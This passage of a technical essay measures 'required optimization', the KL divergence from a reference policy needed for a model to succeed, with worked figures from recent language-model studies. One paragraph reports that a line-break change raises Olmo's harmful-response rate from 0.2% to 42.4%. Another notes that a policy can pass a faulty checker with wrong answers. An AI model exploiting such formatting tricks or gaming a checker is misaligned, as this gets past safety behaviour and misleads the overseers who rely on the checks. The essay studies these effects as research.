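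van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, use a quantity that does so. The relevant information of a task is the least mutual information between states and actions among all policies that reach a set level of performance. This is very close to required optimization. Mutual information equals the average divergence from the policy's own overall behaviour, and no other reference that ignores the situation gives a smaller value. Relevant information is therefore the optimization required from the most favourable reference of that kind. In the umbrella example, that reference always goes out and takes an umbrella half the time, and the minimum falls from 1.49 bits to 0.92.

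The original version of relevant information considered one decision at a time and held the distribution of states fixed. But an agent can choose a route that demands less attention, such as a well-trodden path instead of a dense forest. Van Dijk and Polani therefore add up the information an agent will need over the rest of the task, taking into account how its actions affect which states it visits. The sum over steps in a KL divergence also accounts for this effect, so a policy can reduce its total divergence by making one unusual choice early that leads to states where the reference already does well.

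Tishby and Polani's *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions* also counts information over a whole sequence of decisions. Its total has one term for how much the agent's choice of action depends on the state and another for how much the next state depends on the agent's action, both measured against a prior in which successive states and actions are independent. Required optimization omits the second term because the policy and the reference face the same environment. It therefore better measures what the agent has to change, while Tishby and Polani's total describes the agent and environment as one system.

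A policy can also contain information about the rules of its environment. In *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an environment with n states and m actions, where every possible set of rules for moving between states is equally likely beforehand. They prove that observing a deterministic policy that is optimal for any non-constant reward provides exactly n log m bits of information about those rules. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits.

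This quantity differs from the policy's divergence. If the reference chooses among the 4 actions at random, a deterministic policy diverges from it by 2 bits at every step. The total reaches 20 bits after ten steps and keeps growing as the task continues, but the policy still reveals only 20 bits about the rules.

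## How the answer changes with the reference policy

Reaching a 90% success rate on the mathematics problem takes 5.51 bits when the reference policy solves it in 1% of attempts, but only 2.54 bits when the reference policy solves it in 10%. The problem and the checker are the same in both cases. A figure for required optimization therefore means little unless the reference policy is specified.

### What each reference measures

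| Reference | Question that the required optimization answers |
|---|---|
| Uniform random actions | How rare is success among all possible outputs? |
| A randomly initialised network | How rare is success for this architecture before any training? |
| A base model | How much must further training change what the model already does? |
| The same model with a better prompt | How much must training still change once the instructions are good? |
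| Inaction | How far is the outcome from what would have happened without the agent? |

If the reference policy picks tokens uniformly at random, the optimization a text task requires depends mostly on the length of the solution, so this reference is less neutral than it looks. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the policy produces any particular 100-token solution with probability 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. Even if 10²⁰⁰ different texts would pass the checker, guaranteeing success takes about 997 bits. A much easier problem with solutions of the same length would take nearly as many, because most of the bits are needed to produce coherent text at all.

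Developers usually choose a trained model as the reference policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as often a fine-tuned model, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) as often the base model, so two published figures for "KL from the reference" may be divergences from different models.

Inaction doesn't work as a reference policy because it gives every other action probability zero, so an agent that ever acts has infinite divergence from it. But inaction does give a distribution over outcomes, since things still happen when the agent does nothing. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room had only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, and the robot always tidies it, the outcome distribution diverges by 11 bits from the one under inaction. This measures the change in the room, and the robot's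 behaviour may have changed by far more.

### The change-of-reference formula

Suppose two references succeed at a pass-or-fail task with probabilities p and p′, both below the threshold τ. Let R and R′ be the optimization required from each. Subtracting one from the other removes everything that depends only on τ:

R′ − R = τ log( p/p′ ) + (1 − τ) log( (1 − p)/(1 − p′) )

When success is rare under both references, the first term dominates. At τ = 1 the second term disappears, and the difference is log(p/p′), the log-ratio of the two base success rates. At that threshold, a reference that succeeds ten times as often lowers the required divergence by 3.32 bits, whether the success rate rises from 1% to 10% or from one in a billion to one in 100 million.

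The change has a limit if no answer is more than C times as likely under either reference as under the other. The success rates then differ by at most a factor of C, and so do the failure rates. Both logarithms in the formula lie between −log C and log C, so the required optimization changes by at most log C. The limit also holds for graded scores and restricted sets of policies, because for any policy π

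D(π‖π₀) = D(π‖π₀′) + average of log( π₀′/π₀ )

where the average is over π's answers and cannot exceed log C.

Ideal training with a KL penalty produces references that are close in this sense. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which studies image generators, notes that with right-or-wrong rewards and a penalty weight of β, such training cannot multiply the probability of any image by more than e^(1/β). It also cannot divide a probability by more than that. Using the trained model as the reference instead of the original therefore changes the requirement by at most 1/β nats, even for tasks unrelated to the training. For the weight of 0.147, which raises the success rate on the mathematics problem from 1% to 90%, the limit is 6.8 nats, or 9.8 bits.

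This guarantee can be weak or absent. The formula gives no limit when there is no KL penalty, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* cites several works that improved performance without one. Small differences also accumulate over long answers. If two models' probabilities for each token differ by at most 1%, their probabilities for a 1,000-token answer can still differ by a factor of about 21,000, or 14.4 bits. If only one of the references ever succeeds, the requirement is finite from that one and infinite from the other.

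Changing the reference policy can also reverse which of two tasks is harder. Suppose we give a general language model and a model specialised in programming the same two tasks, writing a correctly rhymed sonnet and writing a sorting program that passes its tests, each with a success threshold of 90%.

| Task | General model's success rate | Bits required | Programming model's success rate | Bits required |
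|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 20% | 1.65 | 1% | 5.51 |
| Sorting program | 2% | 4.61 | 40% | 0.79 |

Both rankings are correct, but the first is useful to someone about to train the general model and the second to someone about to train the other model. The order is guaranteed to stay the same only if the two requirements differ by more than 2 log C, because each can change by at most log C.

### Two tokens that nearly double a success rate

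A very small intervention can greatly change a real model's base success rate. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of each answer from Olmo-3-7B, an open base model from the Allen Institute for AI, and let the model write the rest. Without this change, the model answered correctly in 42% of attempts on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. When every answer began with a full stop and a blank line, followed by "Okay", it was correct in 78%. The released version of Olmo trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

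The two tokens contain no instruction and no example. Wang and colleagues found them by listing 20 openings the model was already likely to write, then sampling 16 answers after each opening to each of 30 training problems. They chose the opening that produced the most consistent answers to each problem, so the search needed no answer key. A prompt optimizer that used information about which answers were correct produced "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which reached only 67%.

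Olmo wrote the two-token cue unprompted with a probability of 0.14, so making it certain takes 2.8 bits. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the same base model with 300 steps of reinforcement learning and no KL penalty. The probability of the cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65, which is a divergence of 0.99 bits if nothing else changes. The probability of Qwen3-14B's own best cue rose from 0.04 to 0.58, which is 1.74 bits under the same assumption.

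The trained model also differed from the base model after the opening, though probably in ways that mattered little for accuracy. The base model scored 78% when it continued from the trained model's openings, while the trained model scored 44% when it continued from the base model's openings, close to the base model's own 42%. The two models differed most at the first two tokens and only slightly at each later token. Those slight differences could still make up most of the total divergence, because the trained model's answers averaged about 9,400 tokens in this comparison, and a difference of just 0.001 bits per token would add up to about 9 bits.

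The cue can count as a change of policy, in which case it gives an upper limit on the optimization the task requires, since a policy that always uses the cue succeeds 78% of the time. It can also count as a change of reference, which raises the base success rate. The table gives the optimization required for a 90% success rate from each reference on MATH-500 and the programming benchmark HumanEval, assuming every problem in a benchmark has the average success rate.

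| Benchmark | Success rate without the cue | Bits required | Success rate with the cue | Bits required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42% | 0.73 | 78% | 0.07 |
| HumanEval | 50% | 0.53 | 70% | 0.17 |

Mathematics is the harder benchmark when the reference policy is the plain model and the easier one when it is the model with the cue, so the reversal in the sonnet example can happen with a real model and a two-token cue. The true minimum divergences would be higher because some problems are much harder than others.

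Fixing the cue can lower the required optimization by only a limited amount but can raise it without limit. On a prompt where the cue's probability is 0.14, fixing the cue makes no answer more than about seven times as likely, so it lowers the required optimization by at most 2.8 bits for any task. If a task needs an answer that begins with any other word, the model with the cue can never succeed, and the required optimization is infinite.

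Small changes in punctuation or line breaks could greatly alter a measurement of how far a model is from harmful behaviour. Wang and colleagues gave Olmo 200 unsafe requests and counted the harmful responses. The rate was 0.2% after the blank line and "Okay", but 42.4% when the answer began with "Okay" and a comma on the same line. If the task is to obtain a harmful response every time, the optimization required differs by 7.7 bits, the log-ratio of these rates.

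The reference policy also includes the sampling settings. The probability of 0.14 comes from the model's own next-token distribution, but Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens more likely. In those samples, 28% of answers opened with the cue, so always opening with it would take about 1.8 bits instead of 2.8.

Other models respond differently. No opening tried on Llama-3.1-8B raised its accuracy above 2% with the same prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already scored 63%, and the best opening added only about 3 percentage points.

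### The price of one route and the minimum for the task

A single model can reach the same success rate by several routes that require very different divergences. Starting the answer with "Okay" raises Olmo's accuracy to 75% even without the blank line before it, but the model starts that way with a probability of only 0.000013, so this route requires 16.2 bits. The blank line alone requires about 2 bits and reaches 77%, because the model nearly always continues with "Okay" in the sampled answers. Required optimization is the minimum over all routes, so a task isn't hard just because one route to it requires many bits.

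Wang and colleagues directly changed how much divergence a route requires by editing the training data. They started from a checkpoint saved before Olmo's mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data. In that data, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning. They repeated the stage on 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the original amount, once with the data unchanged and once with "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout. In a third run, they also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in short question-and-answer texts.

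| Opening after the blank line | Unedited data | "Okay" becomes "Chicken" | "Question:" also becomes "Okay," |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own choice, with or without a blank line | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

These MATH-500 scores are lower than the earlier ones because the runs were shorter and the answers had a tighter length limit.

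Renaming the word reduced the probability of "Okay" after the blank line from 0.15 to about 5 in 10 million. The divergence needed to choose that word therefore rose from 2.7 bits to about 21, not counting the divergence needed for the blank line. With a sampling rule that excludes unlikely tokens, it would be infinite. Yet the cue still worked when Wang and colleagues supplied it, perhaps because "Okay" already helped before mid-training.

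The task's minimum did not rise, even though the route through "Okay" came to require 18 more bits. The success rate without a cue rose from 13.8% to 23.3%, so the change-of-reference formula gives a fall of 0.76 bits at a threshold of 100%, again treating all problems alike. Wang and colleagues did not establish why accuracy improved, though the edited model more often began with a solution instead of a bare answer.

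When the reference policy loses a route to success, the increase in the minimum depends on the share of successes lost with it. If a route accounts for a share s of the reference's successes and all those attempts become failures, the minimum at a 100% threshold rises by log(1/(1 − s)). Half of the released Olmo's correct answers began with the blank line. Losing all of them would raise the minimum by one bit, however much divergence it would take to make the model produce the blank line again.

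"Chicken" shows how a new route can replace the old one. After the first edit, it worked nearly as well as "Okay", but the model chose it with a probability below 0.10, so selecting it required more than 3.3 bits. After the second edit, its probability was 0.19, which reduced the requirement to 2.4 bits. A rerun of the first edit on the full 100 billion tokens gave the same pattern, with success rates of 77% after "Chicken", 75% after "Okay" and 58% without a cue, compared with 47% without a cue for the unedited model.

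The second edit changed both how often the model wrote "Okay" and what it wrote next. The model now followed the word with a new question, so the same two tokens did little to help it succeed. How useful an opening is depends on the reference policy, because that policy generates the rest of the answer.

### Prompts as part of the reference

A better prompt can raise the base success rate without changing the model's weights. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA, a prompt optimizer in which a second model reads failed attempts and suggests edits to the prompt. Before any training, the optimized prompt raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 2.6% to 10.1% on HoVer-hard, a test of checking claims against several documents. On CodeIO, where the model predicts a program's output, the rate rose from 22.8% to 30.2%.

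By the change-of-reference formula, these prompts reduce the required optimization by 1.96 bits and 0.41 bits at a threshold of 100%. If every problem in HoVer-hard has the average success rate, the requirement at a more realistic threshold of 20% falls from 0.36 bits to 0.06 bits, so the prompt provides most of the optimization needed.

Optimizing the prompt didn't by itself lead to better trained models. When Tiwari and colleagues optimized the prompt once, froze it and then trained the weights, the model scored 41.5% on CodeIO and 19.3% on HoVer-hard, almost the same as the 41.4% and 19.7% it reached without the optimized prompt. Without that prompt, the model eventually learned from training what the prompt would have supplied. Fast-Slow Training, which revises a set of prompts every few steps while reinforcement learning updates the weights, did better, at 43.7% on CodeIO and 22.9% on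 HoVer-hard.

Fast-Slow Training also reached the same reward with up to 70% less KL divergence from the base model than reinforcement learning alone. On HoVer-hard with the larger Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 78%. There was no reduction on the Polaris mathematics problems. Tiwari and colleagues suggest this is because their starting model there was worse at following instructions, but they have not tested this explanation.

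Tiwari and colleagues intend the divergence to measure how far the weights have moved, which leaves out the prompt's effect on behaviour. It therefore doesn't show that the prompts let the model succeed with less optimization. The full system could be as far from the base model without the optimized prompt as the ordinarily trained model is, or further. On CodeIO, the weights from Fast-Slow Training scored 43.1% with their prompt and 25.1% without it, while ordinary training reached 38.1% with no special prompt. A fair comparison of total divergence would measure both systems against the same reference, with one fixed prompt.

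If the reference policy includes a prompt, the prompt has to be restricted, because one that contains the solution makes the required optimization zero for any problem. A sensible rule is to fix the prompt before seeing the individual problem. The GEPA prompts mostly follow this rule, since they consist of general advice such as keeping full precision in arithmetic. But they were written in response to the model's mistakes on the same kind of task, so they still supply information that training would otherwise have to provide.

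### The dispute over defaults

Some critics think that the need for a reference undermines the approach. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* found it odd that learning more about an agent's inner workings should make its behaviour count as less optimized. Someone who wrote the optimization algorithm and knows where it will end up isn't surprised when it succeeds, which raises the question of whether it is then still an optimizer.

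Altair replied that the measure is meant to be relative to a prior. It is how surprising the result would be to someone who believed that no optimizer was present. Someone who takes the optimizer into account will be less surprised, but that is a different quantity. Altair also said that the measure does not define optimization, just as an object has a length but is not defined as a thing with length.

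Another commenter thought this comparison failed because an object's length doesn't depend on the observer, as a prior does. They argued that a measure of optimization should reflect that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A default distribution could make tacos rarer in deserts, but someone has to work out how much rarer. The commenter called constructing the right default "the entire problem", since it amounts to working out what makes some tasks harder than others.

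Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agency, raises a related difficulty using an example from Yudkowsky. A friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict the turns but can predict the arrival. One could measure the friend's optimization against a driver who turns at random. With ten junctions, three choices at each and only one route that works, random turning succeeds once in 59,049 trips, so reliable arrival takes 15.8 bits. But Yudkowsky doesn't believe the friend turns at random. He expects the friend to reach the airport whichever way they turn first, so using his beliefs as the reference gives an answer close to zero bits.

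We get the larger number only if we forget that the driver is an agent while keeping everything else we know about the city. Demski suspects that a general procedure for doing this would itself need a way to detect agents. If so, we could use the measure to confirm that something we had already picked out is an agent, but not to find agents.

These objections are strong when the default exists only in someone's beliefs, but much weaker when the reference is a policy that people can run. Nobody has to forget anything to compare a trained model with its saved base model. The commenter who discussed the tidying robot similarly pointed out that one can set up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without, and record what happens. In the taco example, the same wandering tourist can be the reference in both places, and the success rates will then differ because Berkeley has more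 tacos.

If the reference policy can be run, the number is a matter of fact, but someone still has to choose which policy to run. Another commenter argued that this choice is unavoidable, and that a measure without an explicit default will contain a hidden one that only looks objective. Without any default, an agent could get enormous credit for "achieving" a world in which the laws of physics continue to hold.

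### Kolmogorov complexity as a neutral reference

Altair proposed that a system is objectively being optimized if the Kolmogorov complexity of its state is falling. This complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of the state, and it doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the state. An ice cube, for example, has lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water. Altair was still working on the mathematics.

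Measuring optimization by the fall in complexity works for the tidy room, which takes fewer words to describe than a messy one. But falling complexity measures order, which many tasks don't require. The measure fails when the successful outcome is disordered. A new pack of cards has a short description, while a well-shuffled pack needs about 226 bits, so a good shuffling machine would count as doing the opposite of optimization. The measure also fails to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the correct number of students at a school was 1,251 and Olmo answered 1,002, but neither number is noticeably more complex than the other.

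It is better to keep the success event and use Kolmogorov complexity only to define the reference. Each possible output gets a probability of roughly 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its complexity in bits, so simpler outputs are more likely. This reference gives some probability to every output that a program can produce. It still depends on the choice of programming language, which affects the length of the shortest program. But a program in one language can run programs written in another by including an interpreter. If the interpreter is c bits long, switching languages changes any output's probability by at most a factor of about 2ᶜ. By the earlier argument, the required optimization then changes by at most about c bits for every task.

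An interpreter of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a task that needs a million bits, but for the mathematics problem it could be hundreds of times larger than the 5.51 bits that developers want to know about. Also, no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

A more serious problem is that Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. If the reference has access to the checker, a short program can go through every possible text in order until the checker accepts one. This program eventually finds a solution if one exists, so the required optimization is never much more than the program's length. That upper limit would be almost the same for an easy exercise and a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for a century. A base model is a less universal reference, but its success rates at least distinguish problems that are easy for it from those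 that are hard.

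## Estimating the minimum

Developers can estimate the required optimization by running the reference policy many times and putting its success rate into the pass-or-fail formula. If chance affects the outcome, this gives only a lower bound. In a set of many problems, each problem needs its own estimate.

### Counting successes

The formula uses the logarithm of the success rate, so the error in the estimate depends on the relative error in that rate. When successes are rare, a count of k successes has a relative standard error of about 1/√k, which produces a standard error of about 1.44τ/√k bits in the estimate. The table gives estimates with their standard errors, and its last row gives limits at 95% confidence.

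| Successes in 10,000 attempts | Bits for a 90% threshold | Bits for a 100% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.54 ± 0.04 | 3.32 ± 0.04 |
| 100 | 5.51 ± 0.13 | 6.64 ± 0.14 |
| 10 | 8.50 ± 0.41 | 9.97 ± 0.46 |
| 0 | at least 10.1 | at least 11.7 |

For the mathematics problem, 10,000 attempts are plenty. If no attempt succeeds, the measured rate is zero and the formula gives infinity, which the data don't justify. A policy that succeeds 3 times in 10,000 on average still has a 5% chance of failing 10,000 times in a row. We can therefore rule out higher rates with 95% confidence, which gives a floor of log₂(10,000/3), or 11.7 bits. The data don't give an upper limit, because the true rate could be one in 100,000 or zero. Raising the floor by one bit requires twice as many failures, so a floor of 20 bits requires about 3.1 million failures.

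Many published comparisons use far fewer attempts. Eight failures in a row give a floor of 1.7 bits at a 100% threshold, and 64 give 4.5. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 language models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from. For four of the starting models, Yang checked 121 cases in which the trained model solved a physics problem that its starting model had failed eight times out of eight. Given 56 more attempts, the starting model solved the problem in 87 of them.

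Yang also collected 160 physics problems that an 8-billion-parameter model had failed to solve during the first thirty steps of a training run. The untrained model solved 24% of them within 64 attempts. Successive doublings of the number of attempts multiplied the share solved by 1.67, 1.53 and 1.39. If every problem had the same low success rate, each factor would be close to 2, so the results suggest that some of the problems are much harder than others. The share solved within 64 attempts rose to 44% when the model could write about 16,000 tokens per answer instead of 12,000. The length limit is therefore part of the reference policy, and reports of the base success rate should include it.

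### Errors in the checker

Sampling more attempts doesn't remove the error caused by a faulty checker. Suppose the checker passes 0.5% of wrong answers. A reference policy that never solves the problem still passes in 0.5% of attempts, so the estimate for a 100% threshold cannot go much above log₂ 200, or 7.64 bits, however hard the problem is. On the mathematics problem, the pass rate would be about 1.5% instead of 1%, and the estimate would fall from 6.64 bits to 6.06. The lower figure is the optimization required to pass the checker rather than to solve the problem, and a policy can pass by writing the wrong answers that the checker accepts.

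Developers who know the checker's error rate can subtract the expected number of false passes. But 10,000 wrong answers produce about 50 false passes, give or take 7, so subtraction can't reliably detect 5 correct answers that also passed. Having someone read the 55 answers that passed is better.

Rejecting correct answers usually distorts the estimate less. A checker that rejects half of them at random adds one bit to the estimate at a 100% threshold. The error is larger if the checker always rejects a certain form of answer, since it may then miss every success on a problem. Yang's checker, for example, could treat 0.000225 g and 0.225 mg as different answers. It marked all eight attempts by the largest starting model, with 32 billion parameters, as wrong on 68 physics problems. Another language model regraded the answers and found correct ones for 29 of those problems.

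### Reaching rarer successes

Importance sampling can measure success rates too low for ordinary sampling. Developers draw answers from a different policy ν that succeeds more often, then correct for the change:

p₀ = average over answers from ν of [ 1 if right, 0 if wrong ] × π₀(answer) / ν(answer)

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out this method for any yes-or-no property of a text. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applied it to harmful responses, and for most requests 1,000 answers sampled this way gave the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. Needing a tenth as many samples extends the measurable range by 3.3 bits. However, ν has to produce the same kinds of success as the reference. If it rarely produces one of them, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample won't reveal the error.

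In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, so they don't need another policy. They periodically shift sampling effort towards partial answers that look more likely to lead to the rare event, based on the model's internal activations.

The earlier task with 20 steps shows why this kind of method can help. The reference gets each step right 70% of the time, so 1,000 complete attempts produce 0.8 successes on average. Suppose we instead run 1,000 copies for one step, discard those that got it wrong, duplicate the survivors until there are 1,000 again, and repeat this for all 20 steps. The product of the 20 survival rates estimates the success rate. This takes the same number of steps as 1,000 attempts, but the error is about 0.13 bits. The method works here because we can tell after each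 step whether an attempt is still on course, which is much harder halfway through a proof.

If success depends on one identifiable action, developers can read that action's probability directly from the model. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on a puzzle game. A key usually opens a locked chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The right move after two failures with the key is to try the hammer, and some models did so as rarely as once in 100,000 decisions. The researchers calculated the hammer's exact probability at each decision instead of waiting for a model to choose it, and sampled only the rest of the attempt. This was easy because the game has a short list of valid actions, whereas a mathematics problem has too many correct solutions to list.

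Some methods for rare events measure a different probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with the chance that a random text makes the model choose a particular next token, where that chance is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The randomness comes from the input, which a policy doesn't choose, so this probability can't serve as the base success rate for a given problem.

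### Ceilings from policies that succeed

The divergence of any policy that meets the threshold is an upper bound on the required optimization, because the minimum cannot exceed it. Developers can calculate such a bound from one known solution, even if the reference never produces a success, because a policy that always writes that solution has a divergence of log(1/π₀(solution)). This bound may be far above the minimum. In the earlier example, the memorised solution gave 16.61 bits, while the minimum was 6.64 bits.

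A trained model can also provide an upper bound on the minimum. Suppose the reference fails all 10,000 attempts, while a trained model with a divergence of 25 bits from the reference succeeds in 93% of its attempts. The optimization required for a 90% success rate is then probably between 10.1 and 25 bits.

The straightforward way to measure a trained model's divergence is to average the log-ratio over its own answers. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that this estimate is correct on average but noisy, and that it can be negative though the true divergence never is. In the running example, where the divergence is 5.51 bits, the standard error with 100 answers is 0.29 bits.

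A popular alternative, proposed by John Schulman, adds π₀/π − 1 to each log-ratio in nats. The extra term averages to zero and prevents any answer from contributing a negative amount. In the running example, it cuts the noise by more than half. But Amini and colleagues show that the estimator's variance can be unbounded, and it becomes unreliable in the same example if the new model instead succeeds 99.99% of the time. The true divergence is then 4.60 nats, which the plain method estimates with almost no error. About 99% of batches of 100 answers contain no failure, and for these Schulman's estimator gives 3.62 nats. A batch with one failure gives more than 100 nats, because failure was 9,900 times as likely under the reference.

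Amini and colleagues recommend a different correction. At each position in a sampled text, they calculate the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, instead of using only the sampled token, and then add up these divergences. They prove that the result is correct on average and never noisier than the plain estimate, and it takes no extra computation. They tested it on GPT-2, an early language model, after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews, and it gave the most stable estimates of all the methods they compared.

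*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) discusses a third estimator, half the squared log-ratio, which is accurate only when the two policies are close. For the mathematics problem, it would give 9.37 nats instead of 3.82.

They also found that many training programs penalize divergence incorrectly, by differentiating an estimate of it to decide how to change the model. Differentiating the plain estimate gives zero on average, so the penalty only adds noise. Differentiating Schulman's estimate penalizes the divergence with the two distributions swapped. A training run with a KL penalty in its code may therefore not apply the intended penalty. The resulting model still gives a valid ceiling on the minimum if it meets the threshold and its divergence is measured correctly afterwards.

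### Bounds from hints

Developers can often get a model to solve a hard problem by adding a hint to the prompt. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, use such attempts to bound how often the model would succeed without the hint. They take each correct answer the model writes with the hint and compare its log-probability with and without the hint. The average difference is the hint reliance, ρ. With p_h as the success rate with the hint, they prove that

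ρ = log( p_h / p₀ ) + D_right

Here D_right compares the correct answers the model writes with and without the hint. It cannot be negative, so

p₀ ≥ p_h · e^(−ρ)

For example, if a hint raises the success rate to 50% with a reliance of 5 nats, the model succeeds without the hint at least 0.34% of the time. Reaching a 100% success rate then requires at most 8.2 bits of optimization, even if nobody has seen the model succeed unaided.

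Yang measured far greater reliance. It was 400 to 580 nats when the hint described the physical set-up of the problem, and 530 to 600 nats for derivations from a teacher model that had received hints. Even at 400 nats, the bound implies only that the unaided success rate is at least about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ times the rate with the hint. The corresponding upper bound on the required optimization is 577 bits or more.

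The true minimum may be far below this ceiling. By the identity above, the gap is exactly D_right, which can be enormous for long answers. If a hint changes the wording of a 10,000-token derivation by an average of 0.04 nats per token, that alone adds 400 nats. The untrained model solved about a quarter of Yang's hard problems within 64 attempts, and for most of those the minimum is probably only a few bits. When a hint leads to answers that the model could easily have written in other words, nearly all the reliance comes from the wording.

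Xia and colleagues designed the measure for training a second model to write hints that help the first model learn. They favour hints with low reliance. A hint to try factoring an expression is better than one that gives the factorisation, because the model could have thought of factoring by itself. They divide the reliance by the length of the answer so that long answers don't count as more dependent on the hint. This may be sensible for ranking hints, but the result no longer bounds the success rate. A reliance of 400 nats over 10,000 tokens becomes 0.04, which would wrongly suggest that the model does almost as well without the hint.

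### Predicting whether training will work

The base success rate also helps predict whether reinforcement learning will find a rare behaviour. GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem, and it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. In the puzzle game, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues therefore counted the groups that they expected to contain at least one winning use of the hammer:

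expected successful groups = sum over all groups of ( 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ )

Here p is the untrained model's chance of winning with the hammer on that problem, and N is the number of attempts in the group. The expected number of groups, calculated before training, was compared with the results of 400 runs. The model learned to switch in one in ten runs when the expected number was about 10, in about half when it was 35, and in nine in ten when it was about 80.

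Counting the groups with at least one success predicted the results better than counting successful attempts. With 102,400 attempts in total, nine out of ten runs learned to use the hammer when the groups had 4 or 16 attempts, but one in ten did when they had 256, because a second success in a group adds little. The group count also explained an apparent barrier. When the training data showed the switch in 1 of 232 relevant decisions, no runs learned it on the normal budget. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs did, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count.

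Required optimization doesn't depend on the budget or group size, so it can't predict these differences by itself, though the base success rate it is calculated from can. If the figure of 35 groups applied to the mathematics problem, training in groups of 8 would take about 3,600 attempts and training in groups of 256 about 9,700. The figure probably doesn't transfer so directly, because it comes from models with at most 85 million parameters, and a lower learning rate doubled or tripled the number of groups they needed. The fitted curve also failed to predict results for new model sizes or for learning rates below those used to fit it.

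The estimate also depends on which successes are counted together. In the puzzle game, the model usually learned in a given run to switch tools for all nine tested obstacles or for none, so a success with one obstacle helped with the others. Yang found no such transfer in physics, where repeated training on 60 hard problems raised the success rate on them from 10% to 28% but did not change the rate on 293 other hard problems. For tasks like these physics problems, developers would have to count successes separately for each problem, and the necessary budget could be much larger.

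### Measuring difficulty with random networks

Some researchers have tried to measure a task's difficulty by running neural networks with random weights, without any training. Policy information capacity (PIC) is the mutual information between a network's weights and the total reward it earns. Policy-optimal information capacity (POIC) replaces the reward with whether the network behaved optimally. Higher values are supposed to indicate easier tasks.

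In *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026) tested both measures on six tasks in which a robot arm has to reach a target. The tasks combined three arms with two kinds of reward. The dense reward improves as the arm gets closer to the target, while the sparse reward improves only when the arm comes within 5 cm. They ran 10,000 random networks on each task.

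| Arm | PIC, dense | PIC, sparse | POIC, dense | POIC, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link, 1 m | 4.005 | 0.085 | 0.0026 | 0.0020 |
| One link, 1.65 m | 4.153 | 0.071 | 0.0041 | 0.0012 |
| Two links, 1.65 m in total | 4.200 | 0.046 | 0.0007 | 0.0009 |

They then trained agents on the same tasks with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The two-link arm was the hardest to train with either reward, and with the sparse reward the algorithm needed an extra technique to solve the task. But under the dense reward, PIC ranked the two-link arm as the easiest of the three. POIC correctly ranked it as the hardest, but ranked the longer single link as easier than the shorter one, contrary to the training results. POIC also rated the two-link task as easier with the sparse reward than with the dense one. Both measures ranked the three arms correctly under the sparse reward.

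Neither measure is a minimum divergence. PIC is high when different networks reliably earn different rewards, even if all the rewards are poor. POIC has a similar problem. For example, when each network either always succeeds or always fails, POIC is 0.081 bits whether 1% or 99% of networks succeed. Choosing a successful network takes 6.64 bits in the first case and 0.014 in the second.

The random networks could still help estimate the required optimization. If the reference policy picks a network at random, choosing a network is like choosing a slot machine, and the success rates of the individual networks determine the minimum. This estimate fails when good networks are too rare to appear in the sample. Nkhumise and colleagues found that, with the dense reward, no random network came close to the best possible average reward. If success required such an average, each of the three arms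 would have the same lower bound of 11.7 bits for choosing a network, so the sample could not be used to rank them. The bound would also apply only to the choice of weights, since many different networks can behave the same way.

Nkhumise and colleagues suggest that the measures fail partly because random weights mostly produce poor policies and partly because the measures don't account for exploration during training. They propose sampling networks with weights near the agent's current ones as it learns, then averaging the results. That might predict training difficulty better, but it would change the reference policy at every stage.

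Required optimization would not pass their test either. If success means bringing the tip of the arm within 5 cm of the target, the dense and sparse versions of a task have the same success event, so they require the same optimization from the same reference policy, although the dense version is easier to train. The two ten-digit locks differed in the same way. A fairer test of an estimator would use tasks like the locks, where the minimum is already known.

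## Slack: optimization applied minus optimization required

Slack is the applied optimization minus the required optimization. Suppose a trained model solves the mathematics problem in 95% of attempts and diverges from the original model by 20 bits. Reaching the 90% threshold requires 5.51 bits, so the model has about 14.5 bits of slack.

The split by outcome that gave the minimum also divides slack into three parts. If the model's success rate is q, then

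slack = [ d(q‖p₀) − d(τ‖p₀) ] + q · D_right + (1 − q) · D_wrong

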